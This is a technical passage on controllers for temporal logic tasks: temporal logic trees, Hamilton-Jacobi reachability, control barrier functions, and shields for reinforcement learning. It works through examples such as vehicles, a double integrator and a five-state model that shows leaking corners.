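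Gao and colleagues' vehicle example illustrates the first iteration. The vehicle moves up to 2 units forwards or backwards in each one-second step, with a disturbance of at most 0.1, and the target begins at position 145. The vehicle is certain to land in the target only if it aims for 145.1 or beyond, which it can do from 143.1. So $Q_1$ begins at 143.1, $Q_2$ begins at 141.2, and each further round extends the set by 1.9 units. From its starting position of 0.5, the vehicle needs 77 steps in the worst case.

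When the part before "until" is itself a temporal formula, the construction attaches a copy of the tree for $\varphi_2$ to each leaf of the tree for $\varphi_1$. This gives Gao and colleagues a tree for every LTL formula. They prove that if a policy makes every run satisfy the tree, those runs also satisfy the formula. The converse can fail because the tree is an under-approximation and may exclude runs that satisfy the formula.

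### From the tree to an allowed set

The tree is computed once, and the online algorithm uses it at every step to find the inputs allowed after the history so far. The algorithm has three stages, illustrated here with a rule that the same vehicle receives later in its drive: stay on the road $X$ until reaching the target $T$, and never enter an obstacle $O$. The tree for this rule has two branches that meet in an "and". One leads from $\mathcal{R}^c(X,T)$ through "until" to $T$, and the other from $\mathcal{RCI}(X\setminus O)$ through "always" to $X\setminus O$.

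1. **Control tree.** The algorithm replaces every set of states in the tree with a set of inputs, starting from the leaves. If the run has not yet got as far as a node, the node receives the empty set. While the vehicle is still on its way, this happens to the leaf $T$. The node $\mathcal{R}^c(X,T)$ receives the inputs that keep every successor inside $\mathcal{R}^c(X,T)$. Both nodes of the other branch receive the inputs that keep every successor inside $\mathcal{RCI}(X\setminus O)$. An "and" node takes the intersection of its children's input sets, and an "or" node takes the union.
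2. **Compression.** Each chain of nodes between one "and" or "or" and the next shrinks to a single node, which holds the union of the input sets along the chain. The union reflects the fact that the nodes of a chain stand for successive stages of one task.
3. **Backtracking.** The algorithm works upwards through the compressed tree. At each "and" it adds the intersection of the children to the parent's set, and at each "or" it adds their union. The set that ends up at the root is the allowed set.

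If the allowed set is empty, the algorithm stops and returns "NExis", for "none exists". Otherwise the controller picks any input from the set, applies it, measures the new state and starts again.

Suppose the vehicle is at position 38.5 in a lane that an obstacle blocks from position 40 onwards. The "until" branch allows every forward input from −2 to 2. The "always" branch allows only inputs below 1.4, because the disturbance can add another 0.1. The root therefore allows inputs from −2 to just under 1.4. Once the vehicle has reached the target, the leaf $T$ receives the full set of inputs instead of the empty set, so the "until" branch no longer restricts the input and only the obstacle rule still applies.

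The allowed set depends on the whole history, since the algorithm has to track which stages the run has completed. Gao and colleagues compare the method to receding-horizon control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input and plans again. In their method, one step of lookahead is enough because the sets in the tree already account for later steps.

The guarantee that goes with the algorithm is a theorem on *recursive feasibility*. It begins with an initial state $x_0$ and supposes that there is a policy under which every trajectory from $x_0$ satisfies the tree. As Gao and colleagues state it, two things then follow:

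- The allowed set is non-empty at every step $k$.
- At every step $k$, whichever allowed input $u_k$ the controller picks and whichever successor $x_{k+1}$ in $\mathsf{Post}(x_k,u_k)$ occurs, there is at least one trajectory, under some policy, that continues the history so far and satisfies the tree.

The premise requires more than $x_0$ lying in the root set, and Gao and colleagues concede that checking whether a suitable policy exists is hard in general. One reason is that an intersection can include *leaking corners*, states from which the agent can meet either of two requirements but not both. The second conclusion is also fairly weak. It guarantees that success remains possible after each step, but not that the run ever completes the task.

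### Two simulations

The first test system is a *double integrator*, a mass that the controller can push in either direction. Its state consists of a position $p$ and a speed $v$, which change every 0.2 seconds:

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+0.2\,v_k+0.1\,u_k+w_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+0.2\,u_k+w'_k$$

The input lies between −2 and 2 and each disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05. The regions in the specification are boxes in the plane of position and speed, so an "obstacle" is a forbidden combination of the two. The mass must visit region A or B, then enter the target region and stay there, avoiding two obstacles throughout. Earlier work by Gol, Lazar and Belta handled the same layout without the requirement to stay. Their method works only for formulas that a finite run can show to be satisfied, and no finite run can show that the mass stays in the target forever.

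Gao and colleagues ran the algorithm from three starting states, and every run met the specification. The hardest start is probably position 1 with speed −5. One obstacle forbids speeds between −4 and −3 at every position from −5 to 2, and the mass can't jump over this band because its speed changes by at most 0.45 per step. It therefore has to move left of position −5 before it can slow down, and there the other obstacle forbids speeds of −5 and below.

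The target region, taken here as the box from −0.5 to 0.5 in both coordinates, is already a robust controlled invariant set. (The bounds in the paper shrink it to a single point, presumably through a misprint.) At the corner where position and speed are both 0.5, the mass is about to drift out of the box. An input of −1.5 or below keeps the next position at or below 0.5 even with the worst disturbance, and the speed also stays in range. The allowed set at this corner therefore runs from −2 to −1.5, an eighth of the full input range.

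The second simulation changes the specification during the run. The vehicle from the examples above drives along a two-lane road 150 units long, and it can also move sideways by up to 0.5 units per step. Its sensors reach 15 units. At the start, its only rule is to stay on the road until it reaches the target at the far end of the right-hand lane. Two broken-down vehicles block that lane, one from position 40 to 45 and the other from 100 to 105, and the controller has no information about either.

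At position 25.5 the sensors pick up the first obstacle. The controller adds "never enter this region" to the formula, which adds a branch to the tree and replaces the root with the intersection

$$\mathcal{R}^c(X,T)\cap\mathcal{RCI}(X\setminus O_1).$$

The existing branch stays as it was. The vehicle changes lanes, passes the obstacle and merges back. At position 86.3 it detects the second obstacle, and the controller adds a third branch. The vehicle again changes lanes, passes the obstacle and merges back before reaching the target. Gao and colleagues then repeated the drive with 100 different sequences of disturbances.

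The formula doesn't require the vehicle to keep to the right, so the controller must do that by choosing among the allowed inputs. Progress also depends on this choice. At the starting position, the allowed forward inputs run from −0.4 to 2, so standing still is allowed, and it would be allowed again at the next step. To keep the vehicle moving toward the target, Gao and colleagues choose only from the allowed inputs that bring it at least one step closer in the worst case. At the start, these run from 0.2 to 2.

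The simulation shows that a controller can extend the tree while driving, but the vehicle model makes this easy. The vehicle has no momentum and can stop or reverse in one step, so a warning distance of 15 units is always enough. A car at motorway speed might get the same warning too late, and its state would then lie outside the new root set as soon as the controller added the rule. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers one fixed formula, and its premise must hold again from the current state after every update.

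### Continuous time: the allowed set as a half-space

Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, build the same kind of tree for systems that move in continuous time according to

$$\dot z=f(z)+g(z)\,u.$$

The function $f$ describes how the state $z$ changes without input, and $g$ describes how strongly each input acts on it. The model contains no disturbance. The logic omits the "next" operator because continuous time has no next step, and its formulas are interpreted over a finite period $[0,T]$.

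Jiang and colleagues find the reachable sets by *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. The method starts with a function that is zero or negative exactly inside the target, such as the distance to the target's edge, made negative inside. A solver then works backwards from the end of the period, assuming the best possible input at every moment. The result is a *value function* $V(z,s)$, where $s=t-T$ is minus the time remaining. If $V(z,s)\le 0$, the system can still reach the target in time from $z$. For "always", they compute the states from which every input eventually leads out of the permitted region, and keep the rest.

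The value function also yields the allowed inputs. After a short time $\delta t$ the value must still be zero or less. To first order, this means

$$V+\delta t\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s}+\nabla V^{\top}\big(f(z)+g(z)u\big)\right)\le 0.$$

Everything in this expression except $u$ is known at the current state and time. Collecting terms gives

$$a+b^{\top}u\le 0,\qquad a=V+\delta t\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s}+\nabla V^{\top}f\right),\qquad b^{\top}=\delta t\,\nabla V^{\top}g.$$

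For a system with one input, this is an upper or lower limit on $u$. With several inputs, it is a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The allowed set is the part of the half-space within the system's input bounds.

Consider a vehicle that has to reach a depot within 5 seconds. Its distance to the depot is $p$ metres, and the input $u$ is the rate at which this distance changes, between −2 and 2 metres per second. The vehicle can cover at most 2 metres in each remaining second, so $V=p+2s$. With $\delta t=0.1$ the condition is $(V+0.2)+0.1u\le 0$, and at the start, when $s=-5$, it gives these sets:

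| Distance to the depot | $V$ | Condition on $u$ | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | −1 | $u\le 8$ | −2 to 2 |
| 9.7 m | −0.3 | $u\le 1$ | −2 to 1 |
| 10 m | 0 | $u\le -2$ | only −2 |
| 10.1 m | 0.1 | $u\le -3$ | empty |

At 9.7 metres the vehicle may still back away at 1 metre per second for a tenth of a second. It will then be 9.8 metres away with 4.9 seconds left, which is exactly enough. At 10.1 metres, in the last row, it is too late. There $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, so the condition is $0.3+0.1u\le 0$. Multiplying by 10 gives $3+u\le 0$, which describes the same half-space. The vehicle would have to approach at 3 metres per second or more, but its maximum is 2. The set is empty because the half-space, which is never empty in this example, does not overlap the input bounds. More generally, if each input $u_i$ lies between $-m_i$ and $m_i$, the set is empty exactly when $a>\sum_i m_i|b_i|$.

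Jiang and colleagues prove that for a single requirement the set is non-empty wherever $V\le 0$. For a whole formula, they combine the half-spaces as Gao and colleagues combine input sets, and prove that the task will be completed if the tree passes an existence check, the system starts inside the root set, and it applies an allowed input at every moment. Because $V$ depends on the time remaining, the vehicle in the example can't delay its task forever. Each second of waiting uses up 2 metres of slack, and when none is left the only allowed input is full speed towards the depot. However, the formula for $a$ and $b$ is a first-order approximation, so with a finite $\delta t$ the value can rise slightly above zero when $V$ curves strongly.

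### A car park with a blocked passage

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to park, using a road network based on an intersection in Eskilstuna, Sweden. The car's state has five components (two for position, plus heading, steering angle and speed), and the inputs are the steering rate and the acceleration. Two parking spots are free, and the car can reach them by going left or right inside the car park. The specification joins two "until" formulas with an "or". The first requires the car to stay on the street or in the left passage until it reaches an empty spot, and the second requires the same with the right passage. Each road's definition includes speed limits and permitted headings.

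The simulated task had a time horizon of 30 seconds. Building the tree took 65.01 seconds on a workstation with a graphics card, and after that each allowed set took 18 milliseconds to compute on average. As the car entered the car park, something blocked the left passage. The controller removed the left branch from the tree and continued with the right one. The set of acceptable states shrank considerably and the limits on steering and acceleration tightened, but nothing had to be recomputed.

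This worked because the designers had made the left passage a separate branch, so the controller only had to delete it. An obstacle in the middle of the street would have changed the sets in both branches, and recomputing them would have taken about twice as long as the whole manoeuvre. The car also had to be in a state from which it could still take the right passage, which would not have been the case if it had already committed to the left. The study shows that the allowed sets can be computed fast enough for use while driving, at least in simulation, and that a controller can react immediately to changes its designers foresaw. Jiang and colleagues leave tests on real hardware to future work.

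The study uses pyspect, an open-source Python toolbox. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues designed it so that one person can write the formula and another the numerical solver. It translates the formula into a series of set operations and passes them to the solver, which may use Hamilton–Jacobi methods or *hybrid zonotopes*, which describe sets by linear equations with some variables restricted to two values. The researchers' example is overtaking a slow vehicle. Before running, pyspect checks that the solver supports every operation in the formula and that the computation doesn't mix under-approximations with over-approximations, since mixing them can admit runs that break the rule or exclude runs that keep it.

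Tree methods can be more cautious than necessary even with exact solvers. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) criticises them for yielding only conservative approximations of the set of states from which a task is feasible. For tasks that require visiting several targets while avoiding obstacles, it computes this set exactly. It does this by treating the states from which the rest of the task is still feasible as a target that moves with time. The method also yields the full set of allowed inputs, so a separate controller can choose among them.

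The exponential growth that made cells unattractive remains. A tree needs no finite model of the vehicle, but the usual Hamilton–Jacobi solvers store $V$ on a grid, and each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points. Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, note that such computations quickly become intractable in high dimensions and that reinforcement learning can approximate the value function without a grid. They work in discrete time with a function $Q$, the best score the system can still achieve on the formula after a given history and next action. The score is non-negative exactly when the run satisfies the formula, so an action with a negative $Q$ makes success impossible, and a filter can block it.

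In a test on a small Crazyflie drone, the task policy was unsafe by itself. A filter that enforced only safety kept the drone safe, but the drone violated the rest of its specification. When the filter enforced the whole specification, the drone satisfied all of it. This is a good reason to compute allowed sets from the complete formula and not just from its safety part. The guarantee holds only for the exact $Q$, though. If a learned approximation is too optimistic about an action, the filter will let that action through.

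### Barrier functions for temporal tasks

Control engineers have a cheaper way to get a half-space of allowed inputs. Instead of solving for the value function, they write down or optimise a *control barrier function* $h(x,t)$, which is non-negative exactly where the system should be at time $t$. The controller then has to respect the condition

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}\ \ge\ -\alpha(h),$$

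where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. While $h$ is large it may fall quickly, but the closer it comes to zero the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. The input appears linearly, which means that the condition again has the form $a+b^{\top}u\le 0$.

The two half-spaces are the same if we set $h=-V$ and $\alpha(h)=h/\delta t$, because the barrier condition then becomes the inequality that Jiang and colleagues derive from the value function. An $h$ taken from the value function describes the largest possible set of good states, while a hand-made barrier may describe a much smaller set, or one that the system cannot stay in.

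*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, gives the usual form for temporal tasks, which goes back to work by Lindemann and Dimarogonas in 2018:

$$h(x,t)=\gamma(t)+\mu(x).$$

Here $\mu(x)\ge 0$ means that the basic fact is true, and the designer chooses $\gamma(t)$. For "reach the depot within 5 seconds", $\mu$ is the negative of the distance to the depot, and $\gamma$ can start at 10 and fall to zero at the deadline. The barrier then allows any distance up to 10 metres at the start, but only a distance of zero at the deadline. Choosing $\gamma(t)=2(5-t)$ gives the earlier example, since $h=-V$.

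The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the barrier restricts the driver's actions. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition for the depot vehicle becomes $u\le h-2$. At 9 metres with 5 seconds left, the allowed set is −2 to −1, whereas the value function with $\delta t=0.1$ allowed −2 to 2. A steeper $\alpha$ allows a wider range of actions now but requires harsher corrections later.

Several recent papers extend what barriers can express or make them easier to design:

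- Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, split the barrier into a fixed part, which captures what the system is physically able to do, and a part that varies with time. They work out when the combination is still a valid barrier, so that a designer can change the timing without redesigning the fixed part.
- *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses barriers for systems where the input acts only indirectly. A car's acceleration, for example, changes its speed at once but its position only through the speed, so $u$ does not appear in the first derivative of a barrier on position. The remedy is to define $\psi_0=h$ and $\psi_i=\dot\psi_{i-1}+\alpha_i(\psi_{i-1})$, and to continue until $u$ appears.
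- *STL-GCS* (2026) treats several requirements at once by taking the minimum of their barriers. The minimum has kinks where two barriers cross, so the controller enforces the condition for every barrier that is active there, which is simple but conservative. As tasks begin and end, the set of barriers switches.

The γ-plus-μ barriers cover only part of signal temporal logic and have trouble with nested operators such as "within 10 seconds, arrive and then remain for 5". Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, remove this limit with a *spatiotemporal tube*, a ball whose centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$ change over time. They search for a tube such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula, and the barrier follows directly:

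$$h(x,t)=1-\frac{\|x-c(t)\|^2}{r(t)^2}$$

The search involves infinitely many trajectories and times, so they check a finite sample. If the formula's worst sampled score exceeds the requirement by more than the score could change between neighbouring samples, the tube is valid everywhere. In one simulation, a quadrotor visits three regions around a building in turn, moving to the next every 6 to 7 seconds until second 42, then returns to its starting area between seconds 48 and 50.

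They compare total computation times, in seconds, on four benchmark tasks. The alternatives include mixed-integer programming and model predictive control, which both optimise the trajectory directly, and funnel control, which keeps the formula's score within shrinking bounds.

| Task | Tube and barrier | Mixed-integer programming | Model predictive control | Earlier barrier method | Funnel control |
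|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one region | 0.35 | 6.95 | 4.56 | 3.93 | 0.15 |
| Visit two regions | 0.42 | 6.91 | 7.46 | 3.77 | 0.14 |
| Remain 5 s in one region, avoid two others | 0.43 | 84.81 | 101.28 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Remain 5 s in each of two regions, avoid a third | 0.50 | 46.09 | 52.44 | not applicable | not applicable |

The tube is fast, but it gives up much of the freedom that made sets attractive. If the formula permits a robot to visit either of two separate regions, a narrow tube leads to only one, and the barrier blocks the other route even though the specification allows it. Das and colleagues also leave input limits to future work. Their theorem guarantees that the robot stays inside the tube as long as the controller can solve for an input, but the half-space of allowed inputs may lie entirely outside the range real motors can deliver.

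An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Approximation-Free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025), gives an explicit formula for the input. The formula works even when $f$ and $g$ are unknown, provided that there are as many inputs as state variables and that their effect has a known sign. It returns one input rather than a set, so a driver or a learned policy has nothing to choose from, and there is no empty set to detect. As the state approaches the wall of the tube, the prescribed input grows without limit, and a motor that saturates will fail to deliver it.

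Input limits are central to Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*. They put a barrier around a robot that is still learning, so that it meets its timed tasks in every training episode and not only at the end. Their barrier measures slack in units of time. For a single target region $P$ that may move at speeds up to $v_P$, with time $\tau$ left to reach it, it is

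$$h=\tau-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,P)+v_P\,\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}}.$$

The numerator is the distance the robot might have to cover if the target moved directly away from it for the whole period. The denominator is the robot's top speed minus the strongest disturbance. When there are several targets, the algorithm first finds an order in which the robot can visit all of them on time, then computes one such barrier per target and enforces the smallest.

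At each step the learning algorithm proposes an input and the controller adds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. If no input within the limits satisfies it, the controller relaxes the condition by an amount $\varepsilon$, at a high penalty. In one simulation the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 time steps, and it did so in 99.56% of cases during training. A harder task, with two randomly moving targets and a moving charger, had a success rate of 95.2%. Both robots earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the area where the reward was.

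Most of the failures were late arrivals. Yüksel and colleagues prove that if $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ for a constant $\gamma>0$, then $h$ never falls below $-\varepsilon/\gamma$, so the robot is late by at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$ time steps. But the controller chooses $\varepsilon$ while running, and the proof sets no limit on it in advance. If a target gets far enough ahead of the robot, $\varepsilon$ grows and so does the bound.

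## Checking in advance that an allowed action will always exist

The charging robot's controller detects a conflict only when no input within the limits satisfies its barrier condition. Engineers would rather know about the conflict before the robot sets off. For a single safety rule on a finite model, they can check this using the winning region computed for the shield. If the starting state lies in that region, the allowed set will never be empty. This is harder to check when a tool computes a separate set for each requirement and then intersects them, as with temporal logic trees. The intersection can include leaking corners, which are states from which the agent can meet either of two requirements but not both.

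### Two goals and five states

The following example does not come from the literature. An agent must visit a place labelled A and a place labelled B, in either order, so its formula is $\Diamond A \wedge \Diamond B$. The model has five states and no uncertainty.

| State | Label | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ (start) | none | $g$ | $h$ |
| $g$ | A | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
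| $h$ | none | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
| $\alpha$ | A | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| $\beta$ | B | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |

If the agent starts with a, it passes through A at $g$ and reaches B one step later. If it starts with b, it reaches $h$, where it has to choose permanently between A and B.

Suppose that a tool treats the goals separately. The agent can reach A from every state except $\beta$, and B from every state except $\alpha$:

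$$R_A=\{x_0,g,h,\alpha\},\qquad R_B=\{x_0,g,h,\beta\}.$$

At $x_0$, actions a and b each lead to a state in both sets, so the tool allows either. If the agent picks b, then at $h$ the requirement to visit A allows only a and the requirement to visit B allows only b, so the allowed set is empty.

A joint computation must track which goals the agent has already visited, so its states are pairs such as $(g,\{A\})$, meaning "at $g$, having visited A". The computation starts from the pairs in which both goals have been visited, such as $(\beta,\{A,B\})$, and works backwards. It adds $(g,\{A\})$, which leads to $(\beta,\{A,B\})$, and then $(x_0,\varnothing)$, which leads to $(g,\{A\})$ under action a. It never adds $(h,\varnothing)$, because the agent cannot reach the remaining goal from either of its successors, $(\alpha,\{A\})$ and $(\beta,\{B\})$.

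| Path so far | Allowed for A | Allowed for B | Intersection | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | a, b | a, b | a, b | a |
| $x_0, h$ | a | b | none | (never gets here) |
| $x_0, g$ | a, b | a, b | a, b | a, b |
| $x_0, g, \beta$ | a, b | a, b | a, b | a, b |

The joint computation forbids b at the start, and after that the allowed set never empties. (The last row assumes that the separate computation also remembers the visit to A.)

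### A conflict with a published theorem

The example contradicts the recursive-feasibility theorem for temporal logic trees, at least as Gao and colleagues state it in their 2020 preprint. The theorem requires that some policy satisfy the tree. The policy "choose a" does, because its only trajectory, $x_0\,g\,\beta\,\beta\ldots$, stays in $R_A$ until it reaches A and in $R_B$ until it reaches B. The theorem then implies that the allowed set is never empty, whichever allowed inputs the controller picks. But b is allowed at $x_0$ and leads to $h$, where the allowed set is empty.

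The proof relies on the claim that each allowed input guarantees feasibility one step ahead. This is true for each branch of the tree alone, but when two branches are joined by "and", an allowed input guarantees only that the next state lies in $R_A\cap R_B$, which contains $h$.

The journal version, *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis of Uncertain Discrete-time Systems* (Gao, Abate and colleagues, 2022), also describes the algorithm as recursively feasible in its abstract. The example counts against this claim only if the theorem in that version has the same premise.

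The preprint's algorithm has a second problem, which affects even the good path. To decide whether the run has completed "eventually A", it tests whether the *current* state has label A. At $\beta$ the agent has visited A and left, so the test fails. Since $\beta$ is also outside $R_A$, the branch for A allows no input, and the algorithm reports that no input exists although the task is complete. The software used for the preprint's double-integrator simulation presumably does record completed goals, because the simulated mass visits region A or B and then settles in the target, which the test as printed would have kept it from entering.

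In *Adaptive Task Planning and Formal Control Synthesis Using Temporal Logic Trees*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) supply this memory through a *task monitor*, which deletes each part of the formula once the run has fulfilled it. In their example, a mobile robot among four obstacles must visit one of two regions, then a third, and finally stay in a fourth. After each visit, the monitor prunes the corresponding branch from the tree.

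This kind of monitor solves the problem at $\beta$ but not the one at $h$, because at $x_0$ there is nothing to delete yet and the tool still allows b. The robot example has a milder form of the same weakness. During the first errand, the allowed set accounts only for the obstacles and the first target. This is harmless if the robot can always turn round and go on to the next region, but if a one-way door led to the first target, the robot could get trapped behind it.

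### Leaking corners

State $h$ is a leaking corner. Jiang and colleagues show why intersections can include such states. They define the *true satisfaction set* $\Phi$ of a formula $\varphi$ as the set of all states from which some control makes $\varphi$ true. For $\varphi=\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$, with satisfaction sets $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ for the two parts, they prove that

$$\Phi\subseteq\Phi_1\cap\Phi_2.$$

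If one control achieves both parts from a state, that state belongs to both sets. The converse can fail because membership in both sets means only that some control $u_1$ achieves the first part and some control $u_2$ achieves the second, and these may differ. The intersection is therefore an over-approximation, which may include states from which no single control achieves both parts. A guarantee needs an under-approximation.

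A vehicle on a line gives an example of a leak in continuous time. Suppose it moves at up to 1 metre per second, goal A covers every position at or below −3 metres, goal B covers every position at or above 3 metres, and the vehicle has 8 seconds to visit both. It can reach A in time from any position up to 5, and B from any position down to −5, so the intersection of these two sets runs from −5 to 5. But the trip between the goals takes at least 6 seconds, which leaves at most 2 seconds to reach the first, so the vehicle cannot visit both in time if it starts strictly between −1 and 1.

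If the vehicle starts at 0 anyway, the allowed set is not empty at first. With $r$ seconds left, the two requirements together confine the vehicle to positions $p$ with $|p|\le r-3$. To touch B at position 3, it would have to arrive with at least 6 seconds left, but it can have at most 5. So it has to turn back before it reaches either goal. The limit tightens until, after 5 seconds, the vehicle is back at 0 with 3 seconds left. The first requirement then allows only full speed to the left and the second only full speed to the right, so no action satisfies both.

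Some leaks never produce an empty set, so a tool that checks only for empty sets would miss them. In Gao and colleagues' driving simulation, the controller adds an obstacle $O$ to a two-lane road by intersecting $\mathcal{R}^c(X,T)$ with $\mathcal{RCI}(X\setminus O)$. Suppose $O$ blocks both lanes. The first set is computed without the obstacle, so it still contains every position before it. The second also contains those positions, because the vehicle can stop there. At every step the allowed set contains at least the inputs for backing away, but the vehicle will never reach the target.

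A single reachability computation removes this leak:

$$\mathcal{R}^c\big(X\setminus O,\ T\cap\mathcal{RCI}(X\setminus O)\big).$$

It contains the states from which the vehicle can reach the target without touching the obstacle and keep avoiding it afterwards. If the obstacle blocks the whole road, this set excludes the starting position, so the engineer knows immediately that the task is impossible. Gao and colleagues build the obstacles into the "until" this way for the double integrator, whose obstacles they know beforehand. For the vehicle that discovers its obstacles on the road, they add a separate branch, which is quicker but can leak.

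Jiang and colleagues suggest that a designer can sometimes rule out leaks by assuming that one of the two sets is contained in the other. This works for two "eventually" goals without deadlines, because if $\Phi_A\subseteq\Phi_B$, the agent can go to A first and still reach B from there. It does not work for some other pairs of formulas, such as "stay at home forever" and "eventually visit the office". The first can be satisfied only from home, and the office is reachable from home, so the first set lies inside the second, but no run satisfies both formulas.

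### Tracking the direction of the error

In their existence check, Jiang and colleagues look for leaks without computing any new sets. They label every set in the tree as exact, an over-approximation or an under-approximation, starting at the leaves and moving up to the root. The operators affect the labels as follows.

| Node | Label it passes upwards |
|---|---|
| Basic fact | usually exact |
| "Until", "always" | the label from below, provided that the numerical solver errs in the same direction; if the set below is exact, the solver's direction |
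| "Not" | over becomes under, under becomes over, exact stays exact |
| "Or" | the common label of the two sets; if one is exact, the other's label; invalid if one is over and the other under |
| "And" | over, if both sets are exact or over; invalid if either is under |

If the root set is non-empty and the check labels it an under-approximation, the paper's theorem implies that some control policy satisfies the tree.

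The car-park task passes the check. It joins two "until" formulas with "or", and if the solver under-approximates both reachable sets, their union is also an under-approximation. The road definitions contain many "and"s, such as being on the street and below the speed limit, but these join facts about a single moment. The control cannot change the present state, so the intersection is exact. The designer should enter each such definition as one leaf, because the check would label a separate "and" node as an over-approximation.

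An "and" between two tasks that take time, by contrast, yields either "over" or "invalid", and only a "not" further up the formula can turn "over" into "under". The check therefore never certifies $\Diamond A\wedge\Diamond B$ in this form. That is correct for the vehicle with 8 seconds. With 20 seconds, the vehicle could visit both goals from every position in the intersection, but the check would still fail. A failed check therefore means only that a leak is possible. Jiang and colleagues leave the repair of leaks to future work.

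The rule for "not" is only partly correct. The extended paper and the conference version by Jiang and colleagues both treat the satisfaction set of $\neg\varphi$ as the complement of the set for $\varphi$. This would be correct if the agent had no choices. But the vehicle at position 0 can either drive to B or stay away from it, so position 0 belongs to both the set for $\Diamond B$ and the set for $\neg\Diamond B$. The complement of an over-approximation of the set for $\varphi$ is still a correct under-approximation of the set for $\neg\varphi$, because no control achieves $\varphi$ from a state outside the over-approximation, so every control achieves $\neg\varphi$ there. However, the complement of an under-approximation of the set for $\varphi$ is not, in general, an over-approximation of the set for $\neg\varphi$.

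This matters because $\neg(\neg\Diamond A\vee\neg\Diamond B)$ means the same as $\Diamond A\wedge\Diamond B$. If the solver under-approximates the reachable sets, the labels from bottom to top are "under", "over", "over" and "under", so the check accepts the formula. The root set is the same leaky intersection as before, and it includes position 0. A designer can avoid the problem by first rewriting the formula so that "not" applies only to basic facts, as Gao and colleagues do. The check then cannot certify any formula with an "and" between two temporal tasks.

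The rule for "or" also depends on the absence of disturbance in Jiang and colleagues' model. Suppose the agent has a single action, and the wind determines whether it ends up at A or at B. The agent is certain to reach one of them but can guarantee neither, so the starting state is in neither reachable set and therefore not in their union. With a disturbance, the union is thus only an under-approximation. The agent can guarantee reaching A or B from every state in it, but the tool may report that a task is impossible when the agent is certain to complete it.

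### What joint computation costs

Sometimes rewriting the formula is enough to make a separate computation joint. A run that visits both A and B visits one of them first (or both at once), so

$$\Diamond A\wedge\Diamond B\ \equiv\ \Diamond(A\wedge\Diamond B)\ \vee\ \Diamond(B\wedge\Diamond A).$$

In the five-state example, $g$ is the only state that has label A and can reach B, and the agent can reach $g$ only from $x_0$ and $g$ itself. No state with label B can reach A, so the second half of the formula adds nothing. The root set is therefore $\{x_0,g\}$, which excludes $h$, and the only allowed action at $x_0$ is a. The remaining "and"s are harmless because each joins a task with a fact about the present state. Gao and colleagues note that equivalent formulas can produce different trees, and here only one of the two leaks.

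The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three goals to more than 3.6 million for ten. Tracking which goals the agent has visited, but not their order, is more efficient and requires $2^n$ copies of the model for $n$ goals. With two goals, the five states become 20 pairs of a state and a set of visited goals, and the agent can reach six of these pairs from the start. With ten goals, the model becomes 1,024 times as large.

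For continuous systems, each non-empty set of outstanding goals needs its own reachability computation. The target is the set of states where the agent completes one more goal and can still complete the rest. If the goals have deadlines, this target shrinks as time passes. Ten goals require 1,023 computations, compared with ten for a tree that treats the goals separately. If each computation takes half a minute, roughly the time per branch in the car-park example, the joint approach takes about eight and a half hours and the separate approach takes five minutes.

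These factors add to the computation needed to describe the system itself, which is already exponential. For arbitrary temporal formulas, the memory is an automaton that can be far larger than a list of visited goals. Changing plans also takes more computation with joint sets. When a vehicle discovers an obstacle, a separate computation needs one new set, whereas a joint one has to recompute every set that the obstacle affects. Separate sets therefore remain attractive on a moving vehicle, even though they can leak.

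### Proper shields

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check the whole specification before deployment. They observe that most published shields have states in which no action satisfies all the safety criteria at once, and that in a complex environment there may be no default safe action to turn to. They want a shield that always has an answer and define it as follows. A *proper shield* is a function

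$$\zeta:A\times O\times H\to A$$

such that $\varphi(\zeta(a,o,h),o,h)$ holds for every observation $o$ in $O$ and every shield state $h$ in $H$. Here $a$ is the action that the agent proposes, and $h$ is the shield's memory of the past. By construction, $H$ contains only states in which the run has not yet violated $\varphi$.

At run time, the shield works as a post-shield. If the proposed action violates $\varphi$ given $o$ and $h$, a solver searches for the nearest action that satisfies $\varphi$. If there is none, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the shield has no action to substitute.

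Calling a solver at each step therefore cannot replace checking beforehand. If the water tank had such a solver and no table, the solver would permit opening the valve at 94 litres, because this breaks no rule at that moment. It would report the conflict only at 98 litres, two seconds after the mistake.

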